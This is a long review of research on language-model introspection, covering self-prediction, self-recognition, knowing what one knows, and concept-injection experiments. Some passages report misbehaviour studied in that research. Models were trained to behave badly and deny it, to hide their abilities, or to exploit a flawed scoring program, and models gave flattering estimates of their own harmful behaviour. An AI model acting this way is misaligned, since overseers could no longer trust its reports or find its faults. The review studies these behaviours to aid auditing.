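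They also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions about itself would change too. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, they trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, the model continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" before this training and "China" after it, so the second character of its answer changed from "o" to "h". On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The new training included no questions about hypothetical answers.

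The trained models could also partly predict how much their answers varied. Suppose a model is asked to name an animal and writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts the second character of its answer perfectly, it should predict "a" 70% of the time. In a test of this kind, training a model on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the error of a model trained on another's behaviour fell only to 21.3.

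Binder and colleagues suspect that the models predict their answers by simulating them. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji" internally and then report the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not introspection in the strong sense, which they think requires a model to represent something about its own states, such as that it guessed an answer. They compare the simulation to judging the sentiment of a review, which also relies on internal states. A reliable simulation would still be enough for someone who only wants to know what the model will do.

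The comparison also used quite different models, so it doesn't have the near-identical control that later tests of grammar judgements used.

### Where the advantage disappears

When the answer was long, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They were asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, and the length of their response. We'd expect this failure if the models simulate their answers, since a network might compute a word or two in advance but not a whole story. The failure also limits the ability's practical value, because it is easier to learn the second character of a short answer by running the model.

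Llama failed in a different way at predicting its own flattery, because it had learned something true about itself that another model could learn just as well. Binder and colleagues asked Llama to predict whether it would change its answer after a question such as "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same when models judged finished claims. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether claims about how their answers would change were true. Training substantially improved their verdicts, even on prompts from a new source. But each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same claims.

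*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the strongest models have privileged access to their own policies (the tendencies that determine their outputs) without special training. But their success on one task didn't simply carry over to others, so it is hard to predict on which tasks a model's self-reports can be trusted.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe this accurately, using nine existing evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. For example, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject, and then asked the model to estimate these rates.

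Their main score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, where 0 means the estimates don't help and 1 is perfect. They also asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| Exact test questions | .24 | .28 |

Telling the model that the question was about itself didn't help. A record of its own measured behaviour helped it reach a correlation of .19, but an outside model given the same record reached .28.

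The average of other models' estimates about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than that model's own estimates did (.35 against .24). This comparison is somewhat unfair, because averaging removes random errors. In a fairer comparison, which took each model's estimates separately, they correlated at .27 with that model's own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour, so they reflected little that was specific to that model.

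Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. A model's statement that "I would never do that" is therefore weak reassurance, and asking about AI agents in general is slightly more informative and less biased.

These results are most convincing where models differ. On questions of ability, nearly all the reliable variation was shared across models, so self-knowledge could add little. Models differed far more in how often they broke a company's policies during long tasks, but the model saw only the opening of each task, so a poor estimate could reflect the difficulty of predicting the rest rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

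The twelve entries included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models' age is unlikely to be the explanation. On the evaluations that allowed a comparison, these three models' self-reports were .02 better than the smaller models', with an interval from −.12 to +.17, so a modest improvement with size remains possible.

Blandfort and Pawar attribute the difference from *Looking Inward* to what information is available in a single pass. The network produces a single answer in one pass, so training could teach it to report a property of that answer. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any one pass, so the model would have to learn it as a fact.

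Teaching a model a fact about its own behaviour is difficult because training can change that behaviour, and the description has to be true of the model after training. Sentences that count their own letters pose a similar difficulty. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

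### Training a model to reveal its habits

Another approach is to train models to describe habits they learned in earlier training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known habits. One mentioned tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own habit. They could attach the same adapter to a new version with a habit that was not included in the adapter's training.

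Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of all three sizes tested described their habits less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) described them 37.7% of the time and the largest (14 billion) 77.3%. These habits were new but of the same general kinds as those used for training.

Shenoy and colleagues also used AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to behave badly in a specific way and to deny it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The scoring was fairly lenient because the agent could make ten guesses per model.

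Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit a flawed scoring program. It admitted to 2 of 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated their common goal, which was to get a high score.

False reports are also a problem. With the adapter, two models that had learned to hide their abilities described doing so in some form in 33.0% of responses. Similar AuditBench models, which were hiding other behaviours but not their abilities, falsely described hiding their abilities in 15.8%. An auditor could learn very little from a single report of this kind, but a difference across many responses could justify a closer look.

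These reports may not count as self-knowledge, because an outsider trained the adapter and can attach it to many models. The adapter may work more like a tool that decodes the model's weights and whose output happens to be in the first person.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides better evidence that accuracy depends on which model gives the explanation. When models were trained to explain a particular model, that model explained itself more accurately than the others did, even more capable ones. One of the three tasks was about how removing part of the input affects the answer, and the other two were about the network's internals. Other models also did better at explaining a model that resembled them more closely, so similarity could account for some of the advantage, as it may in *Looking Inward*.

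### Judging one's own temperature

In the dispute about sampling temperature, the model has to judge what the text it has already written shows about it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan chose temperature partly because people have no such setting, so a model can't answer by imitating human introspection.

Comşa and Shanahan contrast this with a case they reject. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and, in describing its creative process, said it had "read the poem aloud several times". The model could not read anything aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating how human writers talk.

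Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature when asked for it directly. It gave better answers when asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged its temperature low, while at a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and judged its temperature high.

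The second case meets their lightweight definition because the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its verdict. They don't require this causal chain to stay inside the network. They also don't claim that the verdicts are reliable, since they only wanted realistic examples for their definition.

Comşa and Shanahan acknowledge that anyone could give a conversation to a different model, which would continue as if it had written the earlier parts. To reduce this problem, they had the model write the sentence and the verdict in a single reply.

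Song and colleagues think the objection is more fundamental. The temperature affects the verdict through a sentence that anyone can read, like the thermometer in their fever example, so another reader could make the same inference with the same effort.

In their first experiment, the word "crazy" or "factual" in the request nearly always determined how a model judged its temperature. The test covered sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Three of the four models also judged their temperature high more often when the animal was fictional.

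The second experiment used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. All four models, including the writer, read each sentence with a description of the request and judged the writer's temperature. Neither these judgments nor the writer's original ones were better than chance.

The first result is more damaging. If the request determines the verdict, the causal chain that Comşa and Shanahan describe is too weak to make the report dependable, even if it sometimes works. The second result is harder to interpret, because equal scores show little about which has better access to the temperature when neither the writer nor the readers can tell what it is. The writer was also at a disadvantage because it gave its verdict at the temperature it was judging, while the readers gave theirs at temperature 0. At high temperatures, random word choices could have spoiled the writer's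 verdict as well as its sentence.

It is also odd to expect a network to detect its temperature, because the setting only changes how the program draws a word from the network's scores after the network has computed them. The network can infer the temperature only from the drawn words it receives as input. In principle, a model might still have an advantage over an outsider with different probabilities, if it could detect that it had written words to which it gave a low probability. The models in the experiment showed no sign of doing this.

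*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals, interprets the result much as Song and colleagues do. The models may know how systems like them write at different temperatures without special access to their own temperature.

### Recognising one's own text

A model can also judge the claim "I wrote this." The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, including a category on introspection. Comşa and Shanahan report that models scored above chance on the dataset but far below people. Binder and colleagues used it to test models trained to predict their own behavior. These models improved at predicting their own tokens, a task that resembled their training, but did not improve consistently on other tasks.

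In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could pick out their own answers to questions inspired by security checks. Comşa and Shanahan say that some models had some success. According to Blandfort and Pawar, two later studies found that models recognise their own text more often than chance, but a 2025 study of ten models found that they rarely do.

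Such a test is hard to interpret even when a model passes. A model that always picks the best answer will often pick its own if the other models are weaker. A model could also pass by recognising a familiar style. Separate classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, so the text contains enough clues for an outsider to recognise the writer. To show privileged access, a model would have to recognise its own writing better than another reader with equal experience of it.

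### Is "I know the answer" true?

A model that claims to know an answer can be wrong about the answer, about its knowledge, or both. Researchers usually ask the factual question in one conversation and "Do you know the answer?" in another, so that the model can't base its claim on an answer it has just written. The obvious score is how often the model's claim matches whether it answered correctly.

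A model that is usually right can get a high score of that kind by always claiming to know the answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Model A claims to know every answer, so its claims are correct 90% of the time. Model B claims to know 81 of the 90 answers it got right and 5 of the 10 it got wrong, and says it doesn't know the rest. Its claims are correct for those 81 right answers and for the 5 wrong answers it said it didn't know, which is 86% of the time. Model B scores lower, although only its claims help identify the wrong answers.

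Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a measure from psychology called type 2 *d*′ ("d-prime"). A type 1 judgement is about the world, and a type 2 judgement is about whether one's own answer is right. The measure needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claims to know. Then

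$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that .5 becomes 0 and .9 becomes 1.28. For Model B, $H$ is .9 and $F$ is .5, which gives a *d*′ of 1.28. Model A claims to know everything whether it is right or wrong, so its two rates are equal and its *d*′ should be 0. (A rate of exactly 1 requires a small adjustment, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite.)

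A weaker model can have the same *d*′ as B. If it gets 50 of 100 questions right and claims to know 45 of those and 25 of the other 50, it is right about whether it knows the answer just 70% of the time, but its *d*′ is also 1.28. Park and colleagues treat a *d*′ of about 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

They tested models on TriviaQA, a set of questions with short factual answers. The two middle columns of the table follow from the percentages they report.

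| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know when right | Claims to know when wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |

Gemini's claims were correct 90.7% of the time, the highest share of the three closed models, but it claimed to know 88% of the answers it got wrong. All three would have made more correct claims by always answering "Yes".

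A model can achieve a high *d*′ without introspection, by judging how obscure each question looks. Someone who has never used the model could guess in the same way that it knows the capital of France but not who ran a village shop in 1890. To check for this, researchers could train a second model on the first model's record and see whether it predicts the first model's successes equally well. Binder and colleagues found only one such comparison, on models about as capable as GPT-3, and describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

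### Testing knowledge without asking about it

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, examines how models use what they know instead of asking them about it. His tests follow research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but may skip a trial when unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The team tries to get as many right as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong. He adjusted for clues such as a question's topic and length, which the model could use to judge difficulty without introspection.

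Many of the models chose to answer the questions they could get right, but not very consistently. Across seventeen models and four sets of questions, the correlation between having answered a question correctly earlier and choosing to answer it never exceeded .3 after these adjustments. Correctness is only a rough guide to confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of the probabilities a model had given to the possible answers. With this measure, the highest correlation was nearly .5.

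The models also misjudged how hard questions were. Nearly 30% of the features that reliably made a model more likely to pass were found in questions it was better at answering. Several models, for example, passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models rarely passed. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either the model or its teammate would have been alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

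The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do this, it has to predict its old answer and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission".

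Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. A model could change its answers more often by choosing at random, picking something implausible, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

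These results are for models released between early 2024 and August 2025, and the newer ones generally did better. The games don't meet everyone's definition of introspection. Uncertainty could make a model more likely to pass on a question without the model representing that uncertainty, and Singh and colleagues insist on this distinction.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Park and colleagues tried to improve self-assessment through training. If they rewarded only correct claims, a model could earn full reward by answering every question wrongly on purpose and always denying that it knew the answer. So they gave 2 points for a correct answer the model claimed to know and 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know. An answer it denied knowing earned 1 point, whether right or wrong. Under this rule, a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

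The score depends on replies from two separate conversations, which suits an evolution strategy. This method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, then scores the copies and moves the model towards the changes that scored well.

Training raised the *d*′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the closed models in the table. After training, it said it knew the answer to 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong. The *d*′ of the four other open models also rose, to between 0.89 and 0.94.

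The improvement extended to a task the models hadn't practised, in which they could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Park and colleagues measured how often three things agreed: whether the model chose to answer, whether it said yes when asked separately "Do you know the answer?", and whether the answer it gave separately was correct. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions on which all three agreed rose from 29% to 60%.

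They also wanted to rule out that the models claimed to know whatever sounded familiar. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to questions about invented events, then trained it to assess its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its *d*′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that its self-assessments drew on what it had learned.

That conclusion seems too strong. The model had been taught half of the questions and got about half right, so it may have been recognising questions it had seen before. The other scores are also odd. After the training, the model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, and its claims about whether it knew the answers were correct 49.0% of the time. Always answering "No" would have scored almost the same. If the published figures are right and all the replies were clear, the model claimed to know almost none of the answers, and the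 *d*′ of 0.65 depends on very few "Yes" replies.

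## Can a model report truly what is happening inside it?

A tester can check a model's claim to know an answer by asking for the answer. The claim "I was thinking about bread when I wrote that" can't be checked this way, because the model could write it whether or not anything in its network represented bread. Researchers can test this kind of claim by putting something into the network themselves and then asking the model about it.

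### How concept injection works

Lindsey calls the method concept injection. To inject "bread", a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its internal state just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining pattern, $v$, is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials.
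4. Ask, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
5. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the pattern to the model's state at one layer of the network.

If $h$ is the normal state at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, the altered state is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Control trials use the same text without an injection, so a model that answers "yes" more often on injection trials must be responding to the change in its network.

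The researcher knows whether a concept was injected, which concept it was and where it entered the network, and can check the model's report against these facts.

The injection has to be the right strength for the model to report it. A weak injection can affect an answer without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied having any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A strong injection can replace the answer with text about the injected concept. After an injection of "vegetables", a model ignored the question and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

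### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine public versions of Claude, all from 2025 or earlier, with 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases like one trial in which the model started writing about amphitheatres, read its own text and concluded that something was wrong.

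Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The test used 50 words, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and picking the best of many settings tends to inflate the figure. In 100 control trials, the public models gave no false alarms, meaning they never reported a thought that wasn't there, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often gave false alarms.

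An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model might also claim a detection only because this lets it talk about the injected concept. But when Opus 4.1 was told it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

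The answers often included details the experiment can't check. For example, after an injection made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 described the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey treats only the detection and the name as verified, and thinks the model may have made up the rest. The test also can't show whether an injection feels like anything to the model. Theories of consciousness differ on whether such reports are relevant, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from them.

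In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected "bread" earlier in the conversation, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, as did injecting "bread" only after the forced answer.

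The model's verdict therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as introspection requires. But the verdict was false, because the model had not chosen the word. A report that draws on an internal state can still be false if someone has tampered with that state.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

Asking a model whether it detects an injected thought tests its judgement, since it has to decide whether the claim "something was injected" is true. Asking what the thought is about tests whether it can produce the right content. Injecting the thought of bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" in almost any context, so a model that has begun "The thought is about" may add "bread" without having recognised anything. But nothing about bread makes "yes" a more likely answer than "no", so this effect doesn't explain a correct "yes".

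*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated the two tasks in two large open models, injecting 821 concepts at many layers and strengths. The table leaves out garbled and off-topic answers, and its ranges show the variation across layers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Claimed to detect a thought | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
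| Also named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

At its best layer, Llama named the right concept in about two out of five trials where it claimed a detection. This figure may be too high, because Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to be extremely lenient. The control trials are also few, and no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Qwen's top detection rate is uncertain too. The paper reports 53.9% at one layer, but a later comparison gives a maximum of 36.6% for a range of layers that includes it.

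Both models guessed "apple" more than any other wrong answer. Their other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, then guess a typical word.

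Qwen does treat "apple" as a typical word in some contexts. It gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to pick a random word. Llama gives it 0.01% for "Name a word", so its preference for "apple" remains unexplained. "Apple" was also among the words that one of the unreleased Claude models most often reported when nothing had been injected.

Three further experiments showed that detection and naming can change separately. In one, the model's earlier reply was the concept itself, such as "Bread.", instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. It caused no false alarms in control trials, so the odd word alone was not enough to make the models claim an injection.

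In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began its answer. Qwen claimed to detect a thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the later half of the network. Much of the correct naming in those cases had apparently come from the injection continuing to push Qwen towards the word as it wrote. Stopping injections in earlier layers made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about it must have survived after the injection ended.

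The third experiment measured how far into Qwen's answers its guesses appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. This fits the idea that the model says "apple" by default unless the injection has time to push it towards another word.

### How much of the detection is a tendency to say yes?

The control trials contain no injection, so they can't show whether the injection itself makes the model more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald tested for this by asking questions whose answer was clearly no. They found little sign of this bias on simple factual questions, but they did find it on questions that resembled the original one. With injections at many layers, Qwen claimed that *another* model had received a thought as often as it claimed this about itself.

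At one of the better settings, where Qwen made claims about itself more often, it still said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than for any of these, so some of the detection seems genuine, but a raw detection rate overstates how much.

Models can also be biased towards answering "no". When the models gave that answer, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on control trials, but later layers reduced the signal. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using injections into an earlier part of the conversation. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that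 AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Their model could also partly tell nine injected concepts apart. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept had been injected, or 1.05 bits with the document. Perfect answers would carry 3.17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of nine. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the remains of an injection may raise the probability of the right answer without the model recognising its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have shown that injected content can survive and influence a later answer, but this doesn't settle whether the model uses that content as information about its own state.

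### How the network reaches "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the detection through the network of Gemma-3-27B. They found that two kinds of features work together. Features are patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and sometimes label.

"Gate" features, in the later layers, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carrier" features, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular topics, such as words about geology when the concept is granite, and others to changes of tone. Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers has a small effect, but together they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no" and allows the model to answer "yes".

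Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. When they set the most important gates in injection trials back to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate levels from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered the share of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The network therefore seems to use largely different mechanisms to detect a thought and to name its concept, as the behaviour of Qwen and Llama had suggested.

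They also tested a simpler explanation, that some concept patterns happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If so, reversing such a pattern should push the model towards "no". But when they took the difference between two easily detected concepts and injected it in both directions, the model detected both injections for 23.3% of pairs. A single "yes" direction can't produce this result, but it may still contribute to detection, because swapping the part of a pattern that lay along one such direction changed how often the model detected the pattern.

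### When the ability appears in training

Models that have only learned to predict text don't pass this test. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials, where there was none to detect, and about as often when there was one. Lindsey also found high rates of false alarms in base models.

Macar and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which later training stage makes the difference. They also trained its supervised version further in several ways. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives it pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a positive score means that the model reports a detection more often when there is something to detect than when there isn't.

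| Model | Detection minus false alarms, in points |
|---|---|
| Released version after supervised training | −11.5 |
| Released version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised version with new DPO training | +14.4 |
| The same, with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| The same, with reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| Supervised version trained only on the better answers | −13.5 |

The ability to report injections seems to depend on comparing better and worse answers during training, since imitating the better answers alone didn't help. The subject of the training examples mattered less. Leaving out any one subject area didn't remove the ability, and training on any single area produced it to some degree. None of this training involved injections, and it's still unclear why learning to prefer one ordinary answer to another teaches a model to report them.

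Other parts of training can hide the ability. Training chatbots to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector to encourage accurate reports raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its network contains no trace of an injection.

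### Does the model detect an injection or just something odd?

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, but argue that many models could pass by detecting anything unusual. In the usual design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected.

In a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", the prompt makes the model's state unusual without any injection, using the words "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

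Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections on the ordinary trials. But when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Taken alone, this result may be due to the limited options, because a model that detected an unusual bias towards a topic could not report that the prompt had caused it.

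The more serious result came when Singh and colleagues offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third answer. Llama then did little better than chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen favoured the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. Each model's prompt included the sentence about being obsessed, so the correct answer was available there.

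Singh and colleagues argue that even success with three options wouldn't establish that a model introspects. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number in the network passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and caused by the altered state, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. Conversely, a system that truly monitored its states might fail to distinguish those caused by the prompt from those caused by an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models lack introspection.

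The gates and evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues found don't resolve this. They show that the model's "yes" comes from something more complicated than a single threshold, but a mechanism that combines thousands of signs of irregularity could still be detecting only irregularity. Singh and colleagues cite the work as a first step towards the evidence they want.

Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which the researcher asks a model to classify its own state without injecting anything. In one, a model learned facts such as "The capital of France is Paris", was given a prompt that named Rome instead, and had to report how strongly its network favoured each answer. After seeing examples, Llama 3 70B chose the correct one of three categories for the strength of the original belief 46% of the time. A simple classifier was right 50% of the time, given only the representations of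 two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them. The model may have been judging how familiar the names were, which requires no access to its own beliefs.

### Information the model has but doesn't report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models from seven developers on ordinary benchmark questions. Ferrara altered one part of the network and asked the model whether its computation had changed. To rule out other explanations, he compared the answers with those the model gave when he changed nothing or disturbed the network at random, and with what a reader could infer from the visible output alone.

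The models' reports were no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. But a linear probe trained on the same internal states correctly detected whether there had been a change 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it classified all 200 test trials correctly, including changes in directions it hadn't trained on. So the test can detect correct reports, and the models' internal states contained the information needed to make them.

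The AUC doesn't show why the models failed to use the information. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, which produces an AUC of exactly 0.5 whatever its network contains. Its stated confidence did vary, and was lower after a real change (AUC 0.647), so some of the information reached what it wrote, even though its yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it. Ferrara's result doesn't refute Lederman and Mahowald's, because his models were much smaller, with at most 15 billion parameters, and the alterations were different.

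A probe also provides a baseline for judging how impressive a correct report is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences, altered the model's internal state while it read one of them, and asked it which one. Asking the question this way avoids a bias towards "yes", and guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

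| OLMo 3 32B | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A linear probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could report it. Even before training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In three other untrained networks, the trace of an injection was still detectable 256 tokens after the list ended. An untrained network can't introspect in any useful sense, so the trace must come from how the network passes information forward.

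The finished base model had learned to report that trace without preference training, even though base models failed the yes-or-no tests. This test was more lenient, because it required ranking nine sentences and choosing the most likely one rather than making a yes-or-no judgement.

The 89.6% also comes from the most favourable setting. When Rubin and colleagues made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time. They conclude that success may only mean the model can read out a signal close to the surface, and shouldn't count as evidence that a model can explain its reasoning. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same signal as the probe.

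### Do the behaviour and the report have the same cause?

Injections are artificial, and people usually want to know about states that a model has reached by itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a test for reports of such states. To pass, a report must be accurate and come from the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes.

They used a kind of training that Plunkett and colleagues had developed with GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B learned to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which hotel Prometheus would prefer. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as price or noise, and the training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it had given each attribute.

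The model learned to choose well before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at .82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only .25 with the weights behind its actual choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were .92 and .83. Its training never included reporting the weights. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to make the choices, but their reports didn't improve in the same way.

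Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the networks. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of the two versions and taught each version a new character's preferences, which gave them 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were.

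The average similarity was .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the others. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for each task were concentrated around layer 38. In the others, reporting relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Turning on only the parts that mattered for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate models than in the others, and restoring the same share took 8 to 12 times fewer parts.

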